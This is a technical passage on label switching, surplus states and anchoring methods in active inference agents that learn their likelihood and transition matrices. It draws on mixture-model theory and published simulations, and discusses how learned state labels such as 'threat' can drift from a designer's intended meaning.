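The agent may also have too few states. Suppose each episode has many readings and stays in one of three conditions throughout: a threat with an alarm probability of 0.8, a drill with 0.6, or safety with 0.1. Threats and drills are equally common. A two-state agent fits these episodes best with an alarm probability of about 0.7 in one column, covering both threats and drills, and 0.1 in the other. Good runs from different starting counts will agree on this answer, up to the order of the states, so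 their agreement doesn't prove that the state labelled "threat" represents only threats. Only adding a third state improves the fit, and the designer then has three columns to name.

### Surplus states

Adding states to be safe has its own consequences, which statisticians have studied in mixture models. Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, show how the exact posterior behaves when a mixture has more components than the population that produced the data. Its behaviour depends on the Dirichlet prior for the components' weights (their shares of the population) and on $d$, the number of free parameters per component.

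If every prior count for the weights is below $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of free parameters in each component, the surplus components empty, and their combined weight shrinks at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of observations $n$ grows. If every prior count is above $d/2$, two or more components tend to merge, describing the same part of the population while each keeps a substantial weight. For a Poisson distribution, which has one free parameter, the threshold is 0.5, so the common prior count of 1 leads to merging. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the threshold is 1, so the same prior count falls exactly on it. Rousseau and Mengersen have no proof for that case and conjecture that the posterior has no stable limit.

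A prior rarely matters this much with unlimited data. It does here because many parameter settings fit perfectly, and the prior determines how much probability lies near each one. Small prior counts favour weights near zero, so the posterior concentrates on settings in which the surplus components are empty. According to *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning* (2024), estimating a single prior count for all the weights from the data has a similar effect, because the estimate shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

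Emptying and merging affect a designer's names differently. If a surplus state empties, its column stays close to its starting counts, and a name such as "threat" may belong to a column the agent never uses. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) points out that there are many ways to choose which components remain in use. If an agent has four named states in a two-state environment, any of six pairs could remain in use, and each pair can match the environment's states in two orders, which gives 12 possible assignments of names.

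If two states merge, both names apply to the same condition and the agent divides its belief between them. In the threat/safe model, two alarms raise the belief in threat to 0.972. With two identical threat columns, each threat state would have a belief of 0.486, and a monitor that halted the agent when either belief exceeded 0.9 would not halt it.

Variational methods often empty surplus components on their own. *Structural learning and local minima* attributes this kind of pruning to the factorised approximation, which treats groups of unknowns as independent. Winn (2004), in *Inference in the Gaussian mixture model*, demonstrates VIBES, a program that automates such approximations, and reports that nine of twenty components remained in use. He adds that the program starts from random values each time, so it may stop at a local optimum.

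One source of this pressure is the digamma form of the agent's update. Suppose two columns both estimate an alarm probability of 0.5, one with counts of 1 and 1 and the other with 10 and 10. If the agent uses average probabilities, an alarm divides the belief equally between them. With the digamma form, the column with fewer counts gets only 0.43. This disadvantage shrinks as its counts grow, but if the agent is also learning B, a state that receives less belief also collects fewer counts for transitions into it. The agent then expects the state less often, and this feedback can leave the state with almost no belief. A designer can prevent this by fixing B so that every state keeps recurring, but any surplus state then has to take over part of some real state's observations.

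### How far the result reaches hidden Markov models

Rousseau and Mengersen's theorem assumes independent draws from a mixture, but the agent's states depend on one another over time. A surplus state in a hidden Markov model can duplicate an existing one, and the two can then split the probability of entering the original in any proportion. A surplus state can also remain unused because the agent never expects to enter it. The difficulty arises near these solutions.

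Gassiat and Rousseau (2012), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models with unknown number of states*, illustrate this with a two-state model fitted to independent observations. In some of the parameter settings that nearly fit, the hidden state hardly ever changes. The chain may then spend almost the whole record in one state, which leaves the other state's parameters almost unconstrained. This cannot happen in a plain mixture, because each draw of the state is independent.

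For this two-state case, they prove that the states merge if the prior counts for the transitions are large enough. The threshold for each count is $3d/4$ in the theorem but $3d/2$ in the discussion after it. They have no result for small counts and could not prove that merging holds more generally. They recommend using large prior counts, which is the opposite of the advice for mixtures.

van Havre, Rousseau and colleagues (2016), in *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states*, proved that surplus states do empty under a particular kind of prior. It gives a large count to transitions into one or more favoured states, and a small count to transitions into all the others, whatever the present state. For a model with three states and one free parameter per observation distribution, their general condition requires the count for a single favoured state to exceed 39 if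 the others are 0.01. Such a prior expects nearly every transition to lead to the favoured state, which is a poor description of threats and safe spells that both persist. Geneticists have long used a prior that favours staying in the present state instead, and van Havre and colleagues see some signs that surplus states empty under it as well, but with little supporting theory. They say the same of the removal of states by variational methods.

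Neither of these theorems covers the discrete agent directly. Both require a form of identifiability in which the second derivatives of each observation distribution carry independent information. In a column of A with one free entry per observation, each probability is itself a parameter, so its second derivative is zero and the condition fails. The theorems also concern exact posteriors, not fractional counts, and do not include actions. The mixture result is still a useful warning to designers that small and large prior counts can lead to different kinds of surplus state, but it does not give a threshold for an agent's B.

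### Counts that outlast their evidence

Once the states have separated, the counts make the arrangement hard to change. The first alarm moved the threat column's alarm estimate by 0.095. After 10,000 observations divided equally between the two states, each column has about 5,000 counts. Even if the agent then assigns a silence entirely to the threat column, the estimate moves by only 0.00016.

Suppose the agent has learned the states in the wrong order, so that its "threat" column holds about 500 alarms and 4,500 silences. The designer notices and adds 8 alarms and 2 silences to that column, and 1 alarm and 9 silences to the other. Before learning began, those 20 counts would have favoured the correct order by about 78 billion to 1. Added now, they raise the alarm probability under "threat" from 0.100 to 0.101. (Choosing such counts in advance is a method of fixing labels.)

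Further observations do not correct the swap either. The agent assigns each alarm mostly to the column that already has a high alarm probability, so the other column gains few of the alarm counts needed to reverse the names. The swapped matrices also give the agent no prediction errors to learn from. This resistance to change also protects a correct label from a run of odd observations.

A designer who expects the environment to change may want the agent to forget. One simple method multiplies all the counts by a factor slightly below 1 before each update:

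$$a \leftarrow \omega a + \eta \, (o_\tau \otimes s_\tau)$$

With $\omega$ = 0.99 and $\eta$ = 1, the total count settles at 100, and the agent's estimates depend mainly on its last few hundred observations. Forgetting also shrinks the starting counts, so that a count of 8 falls to 0.0003 after 1,000 steps. By then, any meaning the designer gave the columns lasts only through the agent's recent inferences.

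A long safe spell can then distort the threat column. With the matrices of the original example, alarms sound at 10% of steps in the safe state, and the agent partly attributes them to threat. It adds about 0.11 counts per step to the threat column, a little over half of them for alarms. If this rate stayed constant, the column's alarm probability would fall from 0.8 to about 0.6 after 300 safe steps, as counts from genuine threats faded and counts from safe steps replaced them. In practice the rate would change, because the agent's beliefs would shift as the column distinguished threat from safety less clearly. If the agent had 5,000 counts in that column and no forgetting, its estimate would fall only to 0.798.

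Even if the agent never forgets old counts, the meaning of a state's name can change when the environment does. Suppose storms also begin to cause spells of alarms, with an alarm probability of 0.7 during a storm. An agent with only two states will probably use the "threat" state for both threats and storms. If threats account for nine-tenths of the time in that state and storms for one-tenth, the average alarm probability is 0.79. If the shares later reverse, the average falls by only 0.08, to 0.71, even though the state now mostly means storm. The old counts would slow even that small change, so a designer would see little sign in the matrix that the name no longer fits.

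## What simulated agents learned when their matrices were left open

Label switching and blending both appeared in an early set of active inference simulations, in which an agent learned to tell eight animals apart.

### Eight animals, eight columns

In *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020) gave an agent a state factor with eight levels, one for each of four birds and four fish. Each animal has a different combination of size (large or small), colour (grey or colourful) and wings or gills. The sturgeon, for example, is large and grey and has gills. One animal never turns into another during a trial, so the B matrix for this factor is an identity matrix, which the agent did not have to learn.

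Smith and colleagues flattened parts of A so that the affected columns gave each feature a probability of about 0.5. They then showed the agent 2,000 animals, with all eight species equally likely, and it updated its counts after each one. During this stage it could not report what it saw or receive feedback. They then switched learning off and tested the agent on 20 trials with each animal. The agent could name a species or say only "bird" or "fish". It preferred to name the species correctly but disliked errors most, so it had a reason to give the general answer when unsure.

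Identical columns would receive identical updates, so the flat columns had to start out slightly different. *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* reports in a footnote that its simulations added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001.

The table shows the results of eight runs of each version. The middle column shows how many orderings of the learned animals are consistent with the agent's starting knowledge.

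| What the agent knew at the start | Possible orders | Accuracy after 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every animal except the sturgeon | 1 | 100% |
| Every animal except the parakeet and the minnow | 2 | 98.75% on average |
| The four fish | 24 | 92.5% to 98.8% in six runs, 72.5% in two |
| Only that birds have wings and fish have gills | 576 | 93% to 98% in seven runs, 84.4% in one |
| Nothing | 40,320 | 81.21% on average, from 68.8% to 91.3% |

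A preprint, *Structure Learning as Active Inference* (2019), gives the same figures, so the results are about seven years old.

When the agent had to learn more than one animal, it often put an animal in a different column from the one used in the model that generated the data. Smith and colleagues expected this, because the agent had no information about which state had produced its observations. The sturgeon could not end up in a different column, because only one was free.

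The agent also merged some animals. In the two weaker runs with four birds to learn, it mistook most parrots for hawks and had in effect learned a single category of large birds. In the weakest run that started with wings and gills, it failed to separate pigeons from parakeets. Failing to recognize one of eight animals should lower the score by at most 12.5 percentage points if the agent gets the rest right, so the score of 72.5% suggests that the agent made other errors or that the percentage counts only the four birds.

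The agent that started with wings and gills became confident before it became accurate. It began to name species after roughly 50 to 100 trials, but its accuracy rose gradually over the next 1,000. During that period it was confident enough to risk its least preferred error, and it was often wrong.

### How the reports were scored

If the parakeet and the minnow have exchanged columns, it is not obvious which reports count as correct. The agent's model specifies the right report for each column, so when shown a parakeet, the agent would assign its belief to the column called "minnow" and report a minnow. Judged by the designer's names, it would be wrong about both animals and could score at most 75% across all eight.

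The published figures rule out that way of scoring. If even one of the eight runs had ended with those two columns exchanged, the average could not have exceeded 96.9%, yet Smith and colleagues report 98.75% and say that animals often ended up in other columns. The agent that started with nothing provides stronger evidence. It reached 81%, but that way of scoring would have given it about 12.5%, because a random order of eight names leaves only one in its proper place on average.

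Some step must therefore have matched the learned columns to the animals before the reports were scored as right or wrong. Neither the article's text nor its footnotes describe that step, although the accompanying MATLAB file should show it. The percentages are best read as a measure of how well the agent separated the animals. They do not show that "parakeet" ended up on the parakeet's column, and the article says it often did not.

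### One look at an animal, or two

Whether more practice could have helped the agent tell the merged birds apart depends on how many times it saw an animal's features within one trial.

Suppose the agent saw the three features only once. All eight combinations are equally common, so each has a probability of 1/8. A model with a single state that gives every feature a probability of 0.5 also assigns each combination 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/8. The agent could not distinguish this model from the eight-state one with any number of single looks. Kruskal's condition fails because each feature has a Kruskal rank of only 1, and the three ranks would have to add up to at least 18.

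Columns that are already precise can make up for this. If the agent knows seven animals and expects all eight equally often, its known columns fully account for seven of the combinations. The eighth column can then fit the record only by predicting the sturgeon.

The counting rule leads to that answer. When a sturgeon appears, none of the known animals' columns match its features, so the flat column gets all of the belief. When any other animal appears, its own column gives its features a probability of 1 and the flat column gives them 1/8, so the flat column gets one ninth of the belief. After one of each animal, the flat column has received 1 + 7/9 = 1.78 counts for each feature. Three of the other seven animals are large, so 1 + 3/9 = 1.33 of the counts for size, or 75%, are for "large". The proportion is the same for "grey" and "gills". As the flat column sharpens, it gets less of the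 belief when known animals appear, which sharpens it further.

An agent can also learn the parakeet and the minnow from single looks, up to the order of their columns. The two differ both in colour and in whether they have wings or gills, so a column that blended them would also predict small grey birds and small colourful fish, but the pigeon and clownfish columns already account for those.

This protection disappears when all four birds are missing. Suppose the hawk and parrot columns both describe a large bird and give each colour a probability of 0.5. The model still gives each animal's features a probability of 1/8, so with single looks, the agent's category of large birds would fit the data as well as the truth. The same holds for its category of small birds, and for any amount of merging when the agent starts with nothing.

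The result changes when the agent observes the same animal twice in a trial. A blended column would sometimes predict a grey animal and then a colourful one, which never happens. Each column must therefore represent a single combination, so the eight combinations need all eight columns. The completely blended model gives a repeated combination a probability of 1/64, compared with 1/8 for the true model. Merging only hawks and parrots still halves the probability of every trial with either bird, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 347 over the 500 or so such trials in a run. With two observations per trial, merging the birds would be a failure of learning, detectable because another model would fit the same data better.

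Smith and colleagues describe two steps in each trial. They mention the features only at the first step and place the report at the second. But in their model the features depend only on the animal, which doesn't change between steps, and during learning the agent could only wait in its starting position. It should therefore have observed the same features again at the second step, unless the code hid them.

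### Could the starting counts have done it?

The starting counts are another possible explanation, because the learning rule can make the columns more different even when nothing in the data distinguishes them. But with single looks and average probabilities, a small gap between one column's feature probability and the average over all the columns stays about the same size no matter how long the agent learns.

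Smith and colleagues use the digamma form of the update, which exaggerates differences between small counts. If each of the two values of a feature starts with a count of $a$, this form eventually multiplies a small gap by

$$\frac{a}{e^{\psi(a)}}$$

With starting counts of 1, the factor is 1.78. Noise with a variance of 0.001 would typically move a feature's probability about 0.01 away from 0.5, so the columns would finish only about 0.02 away from 0.5, and the agent could hardly tell any animals apart. With starting counts of 0.25, the noise has a larger effect and the factor is 17, which is enough to drive columns towards definite animals. The article does not give the starting counts, so the noise could still have had this effect.

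Two looks would separate the columns with either setting. If the agent uses both looks when it assigns counts, the gap grows in proportion to a column's total count. Starting from counts of 1, a column's total for each feature would grow about 250-fold over 2,000 trials, far more than is needed given the noise.

Repeated features are therefore the most likely reason that the agent could learn four or more animals, while its precise columns were enough for the sturgeon, the parakeet and the minnow. An agent with a threat state would not automatically have either advantage. A designer who has to learn A may not have seven trustworthy columns to begin with. Alarms are also noisy, and the argument that every column must settle on one combination works only because each animal always looks the same.

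### More columns than animals

In another set of simulations, the agent learned D along with A and saw only two to seven of the eight animals, 250 times each. Smith and colleagues then applied Bayesian model reduction, which uses the counts from a large model to calculate how well simpler versions would have explained the same data, without refitting. Here the simpler versions treated some animals as unlikely to appear. The aim was to find unneeded columns that the agent could reset and use later for new animals.

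| Animals shown | Runs out of 100 that kept the right number | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | Kept 6 (31 runs) |
| 6 | 69 | Kept 7 (18 runs) |
| 5 | 80 | Kept 6 (16 runs) |
| 4 | 45 | Kept 5 (30 runs) |
| 3 | 0 | Kept 2 (89 runs) |
| 2 | 0 | Kept 5 (57 runs) |

When there was one bird and one fish, the agent spread each over two or three columns, and the reduction step failed to remove the copies. Such copies split the agent's belief between them, as the duplicated threat state did.

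This qualifies Smith and colleagues' claim earlier in the article that the agent cannot learn duplicate states, because it uses an empty column only when no existing column explains an animal better. They tested this with an agent that already had precise columns for seven animals. It left the eighth column unused during 80 trials with those animals, then filled it correctly during 20 trials with a hawk. If all eight columns instead start nearly flat, the first bird fits them all about equally well, so the agent can begin to learn it in several columns at once.

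The errors came from learning A. When Smith and colleagues gave the agent the correct A matrix and let it learn only D, the reduction step picked the right model every time.

They also question whether recovering the true number of animals is the right test. A coarser model can be simpler and still explain the data well, and it may serve an agent better if the finer distinctions do not affect what the agent needs to do. That standard is reasonable for an agent judged by its predictions or rewards. It is less useful to a designer who has written a rule about parrots and finds that the agent has a state for large birds instead. Even a run that keeps the right number of columns may have the wrong names on them, which the counts in the table do not measure.

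### Rooms with the same layout

The animal agent learned passively. Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, built on that work with agents that chose where to go. Their environment has several rooms, including two pairs with identical layouts, and each room has a reward at one location. One level of the agent's model covers movement within a room, and a higher level covers movement between rooms. At the start, the agent has only a vague idea of what kinds of room exist and doesn't know which room it is in. The agents learned likelihood mappings, and Bayesian model reduction then simplified them.

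Neacsu and colleagues report that the agents' representations reflected the symmetry between rooms with the same layout. This is the right thing to learn if two rooms give the same observations at every location. In that case, a designer who called one room "nursery" and its twin "store room" could not tell from the learned observation patterns which was which. The agent would need another source of information, such as the route between the rooms. Shaw and colleagues found the same limit for groups of states that look alike.

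Neacsu and colleagues expected agents to find the reward more often, and collect more of it, as they learned. If the reward is in the same place in both rooms of a pair, an agent could do well on both measures even with the rooms' names swapped. The swap would matter only if a rule treated the rooms differently, such as one that kept the agent out of the nursery.

### Symmetric rules with fixed colours

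A different kind of symmetry appears in the three-ball task of Friston and colleagues, where an agent works out which colour is correct. The true rule depends on the centre ball. If that ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball.

Many of the candidate rules are mirror images of one another. One mirrored rule swaps left and right, so that a red centre ball points to the right ball and a blue one to the left. It differs from the true rule only in its labels, but the agent can tell them apart from the outcome of a single choice. If the centre ball is red, the left ball green and the right ball blue, then green is correct under the true rule and blue under the mirrored one.

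That test works because the agent already knows what it will see when it looks at each ball, which fixes the names of the colours. Friston and colleagues use the symmetry only to narrow the list of candidate rules. The agent then chooses actions partly to find out which candidate is right. Their results concern how quickly an agent can find a rule when its state names are already fixed. They call this only a partial solution to the larger problem, because the agent starts with a learned model of the game.

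### Exploring in order to learn A and B

Work from October 2026 deals with an agent that knows neither matrix in advance. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, asks how such an agent should plan. The difficulty lies in the novelty term, the part of an action's score that rewards learning about the matrices. For A it is the expected value of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(\theta_A \mid o, s)\;\|\;q(\theta_A)\,\big]$$

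Here $q(\theta_A)$ is the agent's current belief about A, and $q(\theta_A \mid o, s)$ is the belief it would hold after observation $o$ in state $s$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two beliefs are. One more count gives a divergence of 0.19 for a column with counts of 1 and 1, but only 0.024 for a column with counts of 10 and 10, so the agent has more reason to visit the state it knows less about.

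Waldeck points out that the approximation behind the usual counting rule treats the matrices as independent of the states and observations. An imagined observation then cannot change the belief about A, so the novelty term is zero. An agent that applied the approximation consistently would lose its reason to explore. To fix this, Waldeck gives each step of an imagined future its own copy of the agent's belief about the matrices. An imagined observation can add a count to that copy, but the agent's real counts change only when a real observation arrives.

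Waldeck tested the method on two grid worlds where an agent must learn about its model to find the safe route. The agent using this method reached the goal in every episode. Other message-passing planners that used the same inference method either stopped improving or took the risky route. By removing parts of the score in some runs, Waldeck traced the exploration to the novelty terms.

In Waldeck's framework, a designer can specify the goal as an observation or as a state. If the goal is an observation, reaching it is no evidence that the agent's state numbers mean what the designer intended. If the goal is a particular state number, reaching the true goal is good evidence that this number has its intended meaning, but little evidence about the others, including any that a safety rule might use.

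It also matters whether the agent learns both matrices at once. A fixed matrix can keep the state labels in place while the agent learns the other, so success in learning A and B separately would not show that the labels stay in place when it learns both together.

### The missing experiment

Most published simulations keep at least one such anchor. Smith and colleagues fixed B, Friston and colleagues fixed what the agent sees when it looks at a ball, and Wilson and colleagues set their maze agent's transition beliefs by hand. Some agents update both matrices, including those in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. But no active inference study appears to have had agents learn A and B together from unlabelled observations and then compared each state's label with the true state.

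The nearest evidence comes from outside active inference. Shaw and colleagues' simulations estimated both matrices, but with randomly chosen actions and a different learning algorithm. They show that the data can contain the necessary information. No one has yet measured how often an agent would label the states correctly if it counted its own inferences and chose its own actions. The animal simulations give some reason to expect a poor result, since the labels moved even when B was fixed, the features were noise-free and several columns were already correct.

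## Fixing the labels before learning

A designer who wants the label "threat" to refer to the intended state has to treat the states differently before learning starts. A few extra starting counts anchor the labels weakly. Stronger anchors exclude part of a matrix from learning or give the agent the true state at some steps. Unless noted otherwise, the examples below use the threat/safe model.

### Unequal starting counts

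A modeller needs only a rough idea of what a threat looks like to set initial counts of 8 alarms and 2 silences under "threat", and 1 alarm and 9 silences under "safe". These counts give the agent its first estimates, so it assigns most of the early alarms to the "threat" column.

That second role matters, as an experiment in Stan's *identifying mixture models* case study suggests. It fits two bell curves, centred at 2.75 and −2.75, under priors that strongly favour a positive centre for curve 1 and a negative one for curve 2. With 100 data points, all four sampler runs ended in the favoured order. With 1,000, one of the four ended in the reverse order, probably because it started near the wrong solution and could not get out. The case study's own explanation is that plentiful data can overwhelm even a strong prior, so that the disfavoured order keeps a significant share of the probability.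 But the reversed run's log probability was about 180 lower than that of the others, which leaves the reverse order with practically no probability. An agent whose starting counts are also its starting matrices begins near the right solution.

The starting counts lose influence as the agent learns. If a column's starting counts sum to $a_0$ and the agent then credits $n$ observations to that column, the starting counts make up a share $a_0/(a_0+n)$ of the new total.

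| Observations credited since the start | Share of a starting total of 10 | Share of 100 | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 500 | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |

Suppose 500 observations credited to the threat column all came from the safe state, and 50 of them were alarms. The column's alarm estimate would be (8 + 50)/510 = 0.114, barely above the safe state's 0.1. The ten prior counts can decide which column is credited with the early alarms, but after that, each column's meaning depends on the observations credited to it.

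Larger initial counts keep the labels fixed for longer, but they also slow the correction of the designer's mistakes. If the designer guesses 0.6 for an alarm probability that is really 0.8, then after 500 observations credited to the correct state, the estimate is 0.796 with 10 initial counts and 0.667 with 1,000.

In an exact calculation, the prior keeps affecting the odds between two labellings however much data the agent sees. Kunkel and Peruggia (2018), in *Anchored Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models*, prove for mixtures in general that the probability of each labelling settles at a value that depends only on the prior as data accumulate. A counting agent cannot store these odds, so its starting counts affect the labels only through its early assignments.

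### Fixed columns, rows and matrices

If the designer holds the threat column at 0.8 and 0.2 during learning, it cannot become the safe column, whatever the agent observes. With only two states, this fixes both labels. With $K$ states, the other $K-1$ columns can still swap, so labeling every state requires at least $K-1$ fixed columns, all different from one another and from the remaining column.

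Fixing a row means fixing the probability of one observation under every state. This is awkward with ordinary Dirichlet columns, because the counting rule changes every entry in a column whenever the column's total grows. A designer can avoid this by giving the known observation its own channel and fixing that channel's whole matrix, while the agent learns the matrices for the other channels.

Fixing all of A, so that the agent learns only B, determines the label of every state whose column in A is unique. It would not distinguish a lull from safety in the earlier example, since both have the same column. If B is fixed and the agent learns A, the labels remain ambiguous wherever states can be relabelled without changing B.

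A fixed column keeps its values when the world changes. If alarms become more common in the safe state, "threat" still refers to a state in which they sound 80% of the time. But if the sensor wears out, alarms might sound at only 30% of steps during a threat. With the threat column fixed at 0.8 and the safe column at 0.1, an average step during a threat would then multiply the odds of threat against safe by 0.65, so the agent would come to infer the safe state during most of the threat. If the threat column had adapted to 0.3, an average step would multiply the odds by 1.17.

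Fixing the column also prevents its numbers from blending, but the agent can still assign other conditions to that state. In the example with drills, where alarms have probability 0.6, each reading during a drill multiplies the odds of "threat" by 1.9 on average. The agent therefore classifies a long drill as a threat, and the column doesn't reveal the error because its value stays at exactly 0.8.

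### An observation that only one state produces

Suppose a microphone picks up breaking glass in 5% of the steps during a threat and never when the agent is safe. If the designer fixes this channel's matrix, one such sound effectively labels the step as a threat, because it raises the belief in threat to 1 regardless of the values in the alarm column. The agent then adds a full count to the threat column for whichever it observed at that step, alarm or silence.

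In topic modeling, an anchor word is a word that occurs in only one topic. An anchor hidden Markov model similarly assumes that each hidden state has at least one observation that no other state produces. In a model of grammar, for example, the word "the" might occur only in the state for determiners.

The assumption is powerful because it removes the hidden state from the calculation. If the two sensors' errors are independent given the state, then

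$$p(\text{alarm} \mid \text{glass}) = \sum_s p(\text{alarm} \mid s)\, p(s \mid \text{glass}) = p(\text{alarm} \mid \text{threat}) = 0.8$$

since $p(s \mid \text{glass})$ is 1 for threat and 0 for safe. Anyone with the record can read off the alarm probability under threat by looking only at the steps with breaking glass.

This can fix blending that reordering cannot. In the coin-toss model, the alarm record fits any pair of alarm probabilities that average 0.45. Suppose the microphone can also pick up a guard's all-clear, which occurs only in the safe state. Alarms then sound at 80% of the steps with glass and 10% of the steps with an all-clear, so threats must be present half the time to give the overall rate of 0.45. With the glass alone, the record would determine the threat column but not the safe one, because rarer threats combined with a higher alarm rate in the safe state would fit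 equally well.

Software can search a record for such observations, but a person still has to name the state each one indicates, using knowledge such as that breaking glass means a threat.

The method's weak point is its assumption that breaking glass occurs only under threat. If the sound also occurs at 1% of safe steps, and the two states are equally common, one sixth of these sounds come from the safe state. This barely affects the learned column, whose alarm probability falls from 0.80 to about 0.79. It affects the agent's beliefs more, because a fixed zero makes the agent certain of a threat at each false sound, whatever the alarm sensor reads. If the zero is replaced with the true 1%, an agent that starts out considering both states equally likely gives a threat a probability of 0.83 after the sound, and other evidence can still change that belief.

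A designer can also create a near-zero factor by accident. With the digamma form of the update, a starting count of 0.01 contributes a factor of about $10^{-44}$, so the agent treats that observation as almost impossible in that state.

### Cases assigned to a state in advance

If no sensor labels the steps, a person can label some of them. Chung, Loken and Schafer (2004) proposed this for mixture models in *Difficulties in Drawing Inferences With Finite-Mixture Models*. According to Young, their method can assign as few as one observation to a component in advance, and it is limited mainly by how willing an analyst is to classify cases beforehand. *Statistical inference with anchored Bayesian mixture of regressions models* (2019) places the resulting model between one in which every case's class is known and one in which none is.

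An anchored case belongs to its assigned component with probability 1. Kunkel and Peruggia prove that anchoring leaves exactly one labelling for each possible grouping of the data if and only if at least $k-1$ of the $k$ components have an anchored case. Anchors also rule out some groupings. If one case is anchored to threat and another to safe, no solution can put both in the same state. Reordering the states after learning would keep such a solution and only number its states.

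To anchor a step, the designer replaces the agent's belief at that step with certainty, and the agent adds a whole count to the correct column. Kunkel and Peruggia show that anchoring has the same effect as a prior already updated with the anchored cases. If every count starts at one, a labelled alarm during a threat and a labelled silence during safety bring the counts for alarm and silence to 2 and 1 under threat, and 1 and 2 under safe. These are the same counts that produced odds of 36 to 1.

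Having a unique labelling doesn't make it the right one. The long-run odds between the two orders depend on how probable each makes the anchored cases:

| Steps labelled "threat" | Odds for the correct order |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 8 to 1 |
| One silence | 1 to 4.5 |
| Four alarms and one silence | 910 to 1 |

A single quiet step during a real threat therefore favours the wrong order, even when it is correctly labelled. Kunkel and Peruggia measure the quality of a set of anchors by the probability of the most probable labelling. That measure would be 0.82 for the quiet step, even though the most probable labelling reverses the names. It indicates how strongly the anchors favour one labelling, and a designer needs to check separately that this is the intended one.

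They tried anchoring on a standard galaxy data set, with five components and one anchored case in each. Two ways of choosing the anchors gave scores of 0.998 and 0.999. Choosing the anchors took 10 to 14 seconds, while two methods that reorder the output afterwards took two minutes or more. With one set of anchors, the mean of the second component was still imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 2, compared with about 0.3 for the components on either side.

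Kunkel and Peruggia recommend anchoring as few cases as possible, because their simulations showed that many anchors can bias the estimates and worsen predictions when components overlap. But their method picks the anchors from unlabelled data and prefers dissimilar cases. For two bell curves with equal spread, the best anchors by one of their criteria are the lowest and highest values. Choosing threat steps by whether an alarm sounded would distort the column in the learned matrix. If twenty threat steps were chosen because an alarm sounded, adding them to starting counts of 1 and 1 would give an estimated alarm probability of 21/22, or about 0.95.

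The advice does not apply when somebody independently knows the true state. If a guard confirms a threat and the designer labels every step of it, including the quiet ones, the labelled steps are a fair sample and more of them are better. They can even distinguish states that look alike. In the lull example, two transition matrices fit every unlabelled record equally well, but one gives a lull a 0.50 chance of turning into a threat and the other gives 0.42. With about 150 labelled lull steps, each followed by a step whose state is also known, the designer could estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.04, half the difference between the two values.

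Labelled cases prevent substitution only if they cover the right combinations. The model with static threat and weather factors has 24 relabellings. If the designer assigns one known threat in windy weather to "threat", 12 relabellings remain, and the threat factor can still track threat, weather, or whether the two agree. More windy threats would not reduce that number. Adding a threat in calm weather leaves 4 relabellings, and in all of them the factor tracks threat.

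### A teacher's label as an observation

*Supervised structure learning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2023) applies labels on a larger scale within active inference. Its model of handwritten digits has one state factor for the digit and another for the style of writing. During training, the known digit is supplied as a precise prior over the digit factor, so every image is an assigned case. The program starts with one style per digit and tests whether to add another each time a new image arrives, up to an assumed maximum of 128.

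Using 2,048 training images per digit, the model classified about 96% of 10,000 test images correctly, which Friston and colleagues call unremarkable beside the 99% of other methods. They also say that discrete models are explainable because their states have meanings people can read. In this model, the states of the digit factor have such meanings because people labelled the images, so the state called "8" means 8. The states of the style factor have only numbers, roughly in order of how common the styles are, and someone would have to look at a style before calling it "slanted".

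An agent with a precise prior can't correct a wrong label. Suppose a teacher reports "threat" or "safe" at every step of the alarm example and is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the alarm. An agent that treats the reports as certain will learn alarm probabilities of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 under threat and 0.17 under safe. It will also learn that states persist with probability 0.76 instead of 0.9, because mistaken reports often look like changes of state. More reports will make the agent more confident in these values without correcting them.

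An extra observation channel handles such errors better. The designer gives the reports their own likelihood matrix, with 0.9 for a correct report and 0.1 for a wrong one, and the agent weighs them against other evidence. If a silence has lowered the belief in threat to 0.18, a report of "threat" raises it to 0.67, not to 1. The channel can include a third reading for "no report", so the teacher doesn't have to report at every step. If the teacher reports more often during threats, the matrix has to include that, because the lack of a report then becomes evidence of safety.

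The designer must fix this matrix, or at least start it with unequal counts. If the agent learns it from equal counts, the symmetry returns, because the agent can put the threat state in position 2, learn that the teacher tends to say "threat" in position 2, and predict every report perfectly.

The teacher's assumed accuracy of 0.9 also needs evidence. In the coin-toss model, any accuracy from about 0.81 to 1 fits the joint record of alarms and reports if the alarm probabilities are adjusted to match. When states persist, their dependence over time can in principle determine the accuracy, but checking the teacher against some confirmed cases is quicker.

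Reports that come too rarely or too late have little effect, like the corrective counts added after learning in the earlier example. If an agent has already learned the swapped order and a perfectly reliable teacher then labels 1% of the steps, the estimated probability of an alarm under "threat" rises only from 0.10 to about 0.11, because the agent still uses its own matrices to assign states to the other 99%.

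Worse, a teacher's reports can consistently track the wrong variable. If the logs behind the reports label every windy night a threat and every calm night safe, the agent learns a factor that tracks the weather. That factor fits the reports exactly, and a stronger anchor makes the wrong meaning harder to change.

### Actions with known effects

An action can also reveal the state. Suppose a lockdown always ends a threat, and the designer fixes the lockdown's B matrix to reflect this. After each lockdown, the agent is certain that the next state is "safe", and it adds a full count for its observation under that state. If nine of ten lockdowns are followed by silence and one by an alarm, the evidence favours the correct order of the labels by about 95,000 to 1.

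An agent can produce such labels whenever it acts, even years after the teacher has left. A lockdown also prevents substitution more reliably than the random flips considered earlier, because it ends threats but does not affect the weather.

However, the anchor works only when the agent takes the action. If the agent orders a lockdown only when it believes there is a threat, an error in that belief also determines when the anchor operates. The designer can prevent this by scheduling lockdowns at random during training. Some actions are also too costly or dangerous to take just for training.

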